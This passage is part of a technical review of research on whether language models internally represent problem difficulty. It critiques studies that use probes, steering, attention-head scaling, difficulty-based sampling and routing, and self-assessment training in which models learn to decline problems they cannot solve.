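| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
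| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The classifiers' average score falls from 0.783 within domains to 0.563 across them. Classifiers trained on code averaged 0.507 on other domains, which is close to guessing, but they reached only 0.585 on new code questions, so they had learned little that could transfer. Without code, the averages are 0.82 within domains and 0.59 across them, and all 20 remaining transfer scores are above 0.5.

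Transfer was best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both require structured logical reasoning. The question format may also explain it, since both benchmarks are multiple-choice and the classifiers may have detected the model's uncertainty between the listed options.

Some classifiers did much worse than guessing when tested on another domain. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another. But both benchmarks ask for one of two answers, so the classifier may have detected which answer the model gave rather than whether it was correct. If a model says "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morality, "yes" will be a sign of an error on code and of a correct answer on morality. The measurements do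 seem to depend on the answer, since in six cases two differently worded prompts that led to the same answers also gave identical measurements. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 questions, which makes extreme scores more likely.

The selected neurons seem to indicate errors without causing them. Setting their activations to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points.

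### Poor transfer can hide a shared part

The large drop shows that most of what Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers learned was specific to one domain. The models may still have a representation of difficulty that is shared across domains, because training a classifier on one domain doesn't favor signals that would also work in others. The selected neurons also varied with the random seed. When classifiers were retrained on the same domain with a different seed, the sets shared, on average, only 47% of their combined neurons.

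To illustrate, suppose hard questions differ from easy ones by one unit along a coordinate that all domains share, and by two units along a coordinate specific to their domain. Every coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe's direction is the average difference between hard and easy questions in its training domains. If there are *k* of these, its AUROC on a new domain is

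$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{2(k+4)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Training domains | AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 |

A probe trained on one domain has an AUROC of 0.94 on that domain and 0.62 on a new one, even though the domains were constructed to share a signal. Training on more domains raises the score on a new domain because the domain-specific signals average out while the shared one remains. Without a shared signal, that score would stay at 0.5 regardless of the number of training domains. Vaddi and Vaddi trained each classifier on a single domain, the setup least likely to reveal a shared signal.

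### Two ways for a planning problem to be hard

Difficulty may not be a single quantity even within one subject. Huang and colleagues tested models on ACPBench Hard, which has eight types of questions, with 130 of each, about formally described worlds, such as trucks and airplanes delivering packages. Some questions are about what an action would change immediately, and others are about what can ever happen. In one of the latter, the task is to name an action that can never become possible. A correct answer is to unload a package from the airplane at a place with no airport, because the airplane can never be there. A model instead gave a flight between two airports that was possible from the start.

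A statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out results better than one with a single scale of difficulty (86.1% correct against 84.7%), and did better on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The researchers call one ability *operational reasoning* (the immediate effects of actions) and the other *structural enumeration* (what can be reached at all). Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but not structural enumeration.

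Huang and colleagues also tried a model in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. It predicted little better than the single scale, and they conclude that the abilities aren't interchangeable. But in that model, success depends only on the sum of the two abilities, so it ranks the questions by difficulty in the same order for everyone, just as a single scale does. A fairer test would let questions draw on the two abilities to different degrees. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's division into eight types may have helped produce the two dimensions.

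A single difficulty scale worked about as well as question type for deciding which questions to help a model with. The help was a verified list of the facts that can ever become true or the actions that can ever become possible. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy was 63.7% when it received the list on questions that depend on structural enumeration, and 64.9% when it received the list on the questions with the lowest average accuracy. However, selecting questions by average accuracy had an advantage because it used measured results for each question.

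Huang and colleagues then tested whether linear probes on a model's activations can predict both kinds of difficulty for a type of question the probes weren't trained on. They trained the probes on seven of the eight types, tested them on the remaining one, and did this for each type in turn. The table gives the average squared error for two Qwen3.5 models, where lower is better.

| Predictor | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
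|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations without the part that problem features predict | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Problem features, such as the number of actions and plan length | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Type of question | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations, with shuffled difficulty values | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The question-type baseline can only predict an average, because the left-out type never appears in its training data. Probes on the activations reduce the error to 18% below this baseline's in the smaller model and 32% below it in the larger one. In the larger model, removing the part of the activations that simple problem features predict eliminates about two thirds of this improvement. The researchers also chose the layer with the lowest error on the left-out types, which makes the probes look better than they are. With only eight types, a few lucky predictions could account for much of the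 gain. The difficulty values come from the results of many models, so they don't measure what is hard for the model being probed.

Format had a large effect on difficulty too. Models named an action that could never become possible 3% of the time, but picked one from a list of options about 66% of the time. If a probe were trained on open questions in one subject and failed on multiple-choice questions in another, we couldn't tell whether the change in subject or format was responsible.

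### Does difficulty affect activations differently in maths?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared how similarly different models represent easy and hard problems. They gave 14 models 200 problems in each of four areas and measured similarity with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

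*X* and *Y* are matrices of two models' activations, with one row per problem and each column's average subtracted. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. A problem counted as hard if at most four models solved it and as easy if at least ten did.

Over all problems, the models were more alike on hard ones (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830), but the areas differed:

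| Area | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Truthfulness | +0.084 |
| Commonsense | +0.007 |
| Maths | −0.122 |

Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed at it must work in similar ways, whereas other questions allow many lines of reasoning. They note that this explanation needs independent testing.

The reversal in maths might also come from the number of problems at each level. CKA tends to be too high when there are few problems compared with the number of coordinates. With only two problems, subtracting the average leaves two opposite vectors in every model, so CKA is always 1. Each area's 200 problems fall into three difficulty levels. If the easy level had few problems in maths but many in science, this bias alone could push the gaps in opposite directions. Using the same number of problems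 at every level would remove this effect.

Even if the reversal is real, it is weak evidence against a general notion of difficulty. CKA compares the whole arrangement of problems in two models, and difficulty may account for only a small part of that arrangement. Each model could still have one direction along which hard problems in all four areas differ from easy ones.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

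None of these studies trains a linear probe for difficulty on several subjects and tests it on one left out. An experiment that did so could work as follows:

1. Choose at least six domains with answers that can be marked reliably, such as maths, programming, law, factual recall, translation and planning. Take questions from several sources in each domain, and include open and multiple-choice versions wherever possible.
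2. Let the model answer every question 50 times under the same conditions, and use its success rate as the label.
3. Select questions so that every domain and source covers the same range of success rates, with similar lengths and formats at each level.
4. Train a linear probe on all the domains but one. Choose the layer and token position using only the training domains.
5. Measure how well the probe ranks the questions in the left-out domain, and repeat this for every domain.
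6. Do the same with word weights, question length and the activations of a much smaller model.

Matching the success rates removes the differences in range that made the AMC and GSM8K correlations hard to compare. Including both formats in every domain prevents a probe from doing well just by detecting multiple-choice questions. With 200 questions in a left-out domain, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.07 in either direction, so adding domains would be more useful than adding thousands of questions to each one.

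If the probe ranked the questions in every left-out domain almost as well as a probe trained on that domain, and much better than the text baselines, the model would have a largely shared code for difficulty. Scores no better than the baselines would count against a shared linear code. If the results fell in between, the researchers could vary the number of training domains. If the probe steadily improved on new domains as training domains were added, and the baselines didn't improve in the same way, that would suggest a shared signal mixed with domain-specific ones, as in the toy example.

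The probe could rank problems well within each domain even if the model didn't use one scale for all of them. On a common scale, a law question and a maths problem that the model answers correctly 30% of the time should get about the same score. The researchers could test this by using the probe to predict success rates and checking whether its predictions for the left-out domain were consistently too high or too low.

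They could also repeat the experiment with a second model that is better at law and worse at maths. If the probes track how difficult questions are for each model, their scores for the same left-out questions should differ between the two models, in line with which questions each model fails.

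## Do models act on their difficulty signal?

A better way than probing to test whether a model uses its difficulty signal is to change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. Probes can't show this because they only read the activations.

### Steering toward "easy"

Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model for maths, using the weights of their AMC probe as the difficulty direction. They added between −3 and +3 times that direction to the activations and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Pushing toward "easy" (negative multiples) raised accuracy at every difficulty level, most at −3. It also made answers shorter, with more Python code. Pushing toward "hard" (positive multiples) made answers longer and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that the smallest push (+1) raised accuracy on the hard ones.

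It is unclear why accuracy would rise, since a model that represents a hard problem as easy should, if anything, check its work less and make more mistakes.

One of the published examples suggests a simpler explanation. On the puzzle about positive numbers whose sum is 96, the model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit, both without steering and at +3. At −3 it set up the inequality, wrote some code and reached the correct answer, 64. Steering may therefore have helped mainly by breaking loops. A looping answer is long, contains no code and is always wrong, so breaking the loop would produce all three effects without changing any estimate of difficulty.

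Loops probably aren't the full explanation. In the same researchers' reinforcement-learning experiment, this model solved 64.7% of MATH500 before any training, so it can't have been stuck in a loop on most problems. Yet they report that the steered answers were shorter and had more code on most questions. But a base model may also keep writing after a correct answer, and steering could have reduced that too.

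Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions. The push to +3 partly makes up for this. It was equally long and didn't break the loop, so not every push of that size does. But a direction for "write code" might have worked just as well as one for "easy". Testing such a direction would help, as would comparing accuracy only on problems where the unsteered model gave a complete answer. Without those tests, the experiment is relevant to the criterion that difficulty should affect effort or method, but doesn't show that the model meets it. Lugoloobi and Russell also steered only one model, and only on maths.

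### Scaling attention heads up and down

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* looks for the attention heads that contribute to the difficulty signal. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the final layer's activations on DeepMath problems, which have difficulty ratings. They then tested each head in that layer by switching off the others and measuring how far its output pointed along the probe's direction. A head's score is its average measurement on problems rated 9 minus its average on problems rated 3.

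In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 responded more to easy problems, and four others responded more to hard ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, heads 10 to 13 responded more to hard problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear pattern.

To make problems seem harder to Qwen, the researchers doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut that of the "easy" heads to a tenth. On problems rated 3, the probe's reading rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The reverse change lowered it to 1.6. This is weak evidence, because the final layer adds the heads' outputs to the activation that the probe reads. If *w* is the probe's direction, $a_j$ the output of head *j* and $c_j$ the factor that scales it, the reading changes directly by

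$$\Delta=\sum_j (c_j-1)\,w\cdot a_j$$

The researchers picked the heads whose $w\cdot a_j$ varied most with difficulty, so we should expect a large change in the reading whether or not the model uses these heads to judge difficulty.

A revised version of the paper adds a fairer test. The researchers used separate sets of problems to fit the first probe, choose the heads and measure the result. They took the readings with a second probe that was not used to choose the heads. They also scaled random heads and heads with outputs of similar size. The table shows how the second probe's reading changed.

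| Intended change | Heads scaled | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (reading should fall) | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| | Similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Harder (reading should rise) | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| | Similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

In Qwen, random heads lowered the reading almost three times as much as the selected heads did, and the attempt to raise it failed. The selected heads did better in DeepSeek, where they moved the reading in the intended direction both times and by more than random heads did. But heads of similar size raised it more than twice as far as the selected heads did. In Llama, only the change toward "easier" worked. Only some of the comparisons support the researchers' claim that the controls had much weaker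 or opposite effects.

It's also unclear how much of the probe's signal reflects difficulty. Controlling for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first word reduced the probe's correlation with the human ratings from 0.846 to 0.100 in Qwen. With the same controls, the correlation was 0.427 in DeepSeek and 0.291 in Llama.

### The effect on answer length

The criterion concerns behavior, so answer length matters more than a probe's reading. The results differ between models. In the original experiment, making problems seem harder to Qwen shortened its answers to problems rated 3 to 5 by 3% to 15%. In the revised tests, making problems seem easier also shortened its answers, by 108 tokens on average. Making problems seem harder to Llama lengthened its answers by 267 tokens. DeepSeek's answers were shorter after either change than after scaling other heads of similar size.

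The researchers suggest that Qwen gives up early on problems that seem too hard. That is possible, and some models write less on the hardest problems even without any intervention. But if longer answers count as more effort and shorter ones as giving up, the theory fits either result. Counting how often the model checks a step or tries a second method would be a better measure of effort.

Llama's longer answers are especially hard to explain by a rise in the difficulty that the second probe measures. The change that lengthened them by 267 tokens raised that probe's reading by only 0.003.

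The heads are also in the final layer, where only one perceptron follows them before the model picks its next word. Scaling them can therefore affect later reasoning only through the words the model writes. A signal that helps a model plan its approach would have to be available in earlier layers.

### Letting another program use the signal

Other researchers use a model's difficulty signal to save computing time. *Self-consistency* is a common way to raise accuracy, in which the model answers a question many times and a program takes the most common answer. Easy questions don't need as many attempts. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's neurons to identify the easy questions.

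Their method starts from maths problems with difficulty levels *d* from 1 to 5. For each neuron *n* in the perceptron layers, they compare its average activation $a_n$ on problems up to some level θ with its average on harder ones:

$$\mathrm{gap}(n,\theta)=\mathbb E[a_n\mid d\le\theta]-\mathbb E[a_n\mid d>\theta]$$

Yoon and colleagues keep the neurons with a positive gap at either of two thresholds and call them *difficulty-sensitive*. Taken literally, this rule would include any neuron even slightly more active on easier problems, which would be about half of all neurons by chance. But they describe the set as very sparse, so they may have used a stricter cutoff.

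A linear probe on these neurons then learns to distinguish level 1 from level 5. If a new question's predicted chance of being hard is below the average for its dataset, the model answers it once. Otherwise it answers in batches of up to five until one answer makes up more than half of the total, with a limit of 40 attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Benchmark | Average attempts | Accuracy | Accuracy with 40 attempts |
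|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.7 | 69.6% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 24.7 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.2 | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8.7 | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.6 | 56.4% | 56.6% |

The method used fewer attempts than four alternatives, including two that keep sampling until about 95% of the answers agree. But much of that advantage could come from its looser stopping rule. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, the looser rule stops after five attempts, so using the probe to answer it only once would save just four. Applying the same stopping rule to randomly chosen questions, and answering the rest once, would show how much the difficulty signal adds. The results on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro have the same problem, so they don't establish that a probe fitted on maths ranks questions in other subjects by difficulty.

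Lugoloobi and colleagues used their success probes to decide which model should answer a question. They chose among GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning settings and two smaller models, picking the option *i* with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i-\lambda\hat c_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ the option's usual cost (on a scale from 0 to 1) and λ the weight given to cost. On the MATH benchmark, this reached 92.1% accuracy for $12.56, while using the high setting for everything reached 92.0% for $40.00. However, the medium setting alone reached 91.4% for $11.78. So a developer could get most of the saving without any probe. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the medium setting was 10 points less accurate than the high one, and the probes allowed the researchers to match the high setting at about two thirds of its cost.

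In both methods, an outside program reads the signal and makes the decision. The methods show that the signal is useful, but the model itself might not use it at all.

### Does the model reason longer about harder problems?

Reasoning models vary how much they write from problem to problem without an outside program controlling it. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on AMC problems that people find harder, even when it solved them reliably. This held at all three reasoning-effort settings, and the relationship was stronger at the higher ones. They conclude that the length of its reasoning follows human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failing.

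The data don't fully support that conclusion. Output length also fell as the model's own success rate rose, and the two kinds of difficulty overlap. Separating them would require comparing problems with the same success rate but different human ratings, and problems with the same human rating but different success rates. This is hard with only five attempts per problem, because a problem the model solves 99% of the time and one it solves 90% of the time will often both score five out of five.

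The success rates also reflect the reasoning the model did before answering. Suppose a model always solves a problem after 8,000 tokens of reasoning but only one time in five after 500. The problem would look easy for the model and the long reasoning would look wasted, even though the model succeeds because of it. This may be common, since the model solves far more AMC problems at the high setting than at the low one. Cutting the reasoning short on reliably solved problems would show how many of them need the extra length.

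A model could write more on harder problems without any estimate of their difficulty. If a solution takes 30 steps instead of five, a model that works through each step and stops at the answer will write more. To show that a difficulty signal influences length, researchers would have to change the signal before the model starts to reason and find a consistent change in how long it reasons. The head-scaling experiments come closest to this, but their effects on length went in opposite directions in different models.

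The researchers who studied the heads also applied their difficulty probe at several points in Qwen's answers. The reading stayed about the same until the end of the answer, where it dropped sharply. This result bears loosely on the criterion that represented difficulty should change with the model's circumstances. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the problem is no longer difficult once the model has solved it. But the last words of a solution look very different from the questions used to fit the probe, which could also explain the drop. Comparing correct and incorrect completed answers would help tell these explanations apart, and so would giving the model a tool that makes the problem easier.

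### Teaching a model to judge whether it can succeed

A model can also act on difficulty by declining a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. Without this training, models are far too confident. Two Qwen3 models chose to solve all 722 problems in a set of Python exercises but succeeded on only 56% and 68% of them.

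To create the training labels, the researchers had each model attempt every question five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three correct answers, because guesses are more likely to be right in that format. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a short rationale and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

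Training can also change which problems a model can solve, which would make the labels out of date, so Yang and colleagues remeasured each model's abilities after training. Reinforcement learning left accuracy almost unchanged, but models given ordinary fine-tuning on the bare labels kept on average only 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science.

They score the decisions by *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions. Each F1 score combines how often the decision is right when the model makes it with how often the model makes it when it should. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the results for two models, including on subjects that their self-assessment training didn't cover.

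| Model | Self-assessment training | Maths | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| | Maths | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| | Science | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| | Maths | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| | Science | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Much of the gain in maths could come from recognizing which benchmark a question belongs to, because GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME differ greatly in difficulty. Shuffling the decisions within each benchmark lowered macro F1 by only 3 to 10 points. For Qwen3-4B, about two thirds or more of the improvement from 0.51 to 0.80 would therefore remain after shuffling. The rest requires telling solvable questions from unsolvable ones within a benchmark.

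The coding results aren't open to that objection, but the models could have improved just by becoming more cautious. If a model can solve a share *p* of the problems and attempts a share *s* at random, its macro F1 will be about

$$\frac{ps}{p+s}+\frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{2-p-s}$$

If the models attempted every problem, this would give 0.36 for the smaller one and 0.40 for the larger, almost exactly their scores before training. After training, they attempted between 83% and 92% of the problems and scored between 0.57 and 0.64. Random decisions at those rates would score between 0.44 and 0.47, so the models were declining the right problems more often than they would by chance.

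Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a habit learned on hard problems in one domain appears on hard problems in another. A model that learned to decline hard maths problems also tended to decline hard coding problems, as expected if it represents difficulty similarly in both domains. The models may instead have relied on cues common to both subjects, such as question length. Fitting a text classifier to the same maths labels and testing it on the coding problems would show how much of the transfer such cues could explain.

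### Is it judging its own ability?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the decisions reflect the model's own limits or just which problems are hard for language models in general. They had each Qwen model and OLMoE-1B-7B, a model from another family, attempt every coding problem 32 times. The Qwen models' decisions correlated with their own success rates at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rate, but with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for their own.

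This is useful evidence that the difficulty signal meets the criterion of being relative to the model's own ability. But OLMoE is a very different model, so its failures may be a poor guide to what is hard for models like Qwen. A model that represented only what is hard for a typical Qwen model could produce the same correlations. Comparing two Qwen models with similar overall ability but different strengths would be a stricter test.

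The researchers swapped decisions between Qwen models of different sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model accepted almost exactly the share of problems that it could solve. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted a share 11 percentage points higher than the smaller model could solve. This shows that each model learned roughly how often it succeeds, but not that it could predict which particular problems it would fail.

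Models that gave their decision before the rationale did about as well, so the decisions don't seem to depend on starting to solve the problem there. Training also worked better than using a separate probe to read an unchanged model's activations. In maths, the probe scored 0.70 and 0.71 for the two models in the table, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs. Training may have made an existing signal clearer, or taught the models to combine several signals.

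The trained models can therefore report their chances of success and act on the report, which are two of the requirements for a general notion of difficulty. But the training rewarded this skill, so the result doesn't show that models have such a notion without that training. The self-report criterion also requires the report to depend on the shared code for difficulty, and Yang and colleagues studied the models' decisions, not their activations. Researchers could test this dependence by steering a trained model along a difficulty direction found on maths problems and counting how many coding problems it then declines.

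### Training on one level of difficulty

If difficulty affects how a model works, it might also affect how well the model's training generalizes. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how well training on questions of one difficulty carries over to questions of other difficulties. They rated the questions in six datasets by applying item response theory to the answers of thousands of language models, then sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned each of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

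Training on one difficulty group usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the original. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. But in ARC, training had almost no effect on other groups, and in GSM8K it helped the Qwen models across a wider range of difficulty.

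We might see this if models represent difficulty and associate what they learn with it. For example, a model that learns to write long derivations for hard problems might do so only on problems it represents as similarly hard. It would then gain little on easy ones.

However, questions of similar difficulty also tend to be alike in other ways. Suppose a dataset mixes logic puzzles and date questions, and training on date questions adds 10 points on date questions and nothing on logic puzzles. If the easiest group contains only date questions, the middle group is half and half, and the hardest contains only logic puzzles, then training on the easiest group will add 5 points in the middle group and nothing in the hardest. The gain would shrink as difficulty rises even if the model did not represent difficulty. Differences in length could have the same effect. In the MATH dataset, harder questions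 had longer answers, with a correlation of 0.56.

Kordi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data because it was similar in all the models. This is reasonable, since many questions that a 1-billion-parameter model can't solve are easy for one with 14 billion. If the pattern depended on how difficult the questions were for each model, it should probably differ more between them. Because the difficulty ratings come from other models and each test stayed within one dataset, the study doesn't show whether models represent difficulty relative to their own ability or in the same way across domains.

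A clearer test would match the mix of tasks, formats and answer lengths across difficulty levels, and measure difficulty by each model's own success rate. Researchers could then train a habit, such as verifying answers, on hard questions only, check whether it carries over to hard questions in other subjects, and see whether steering the model toward "easy" removes it.
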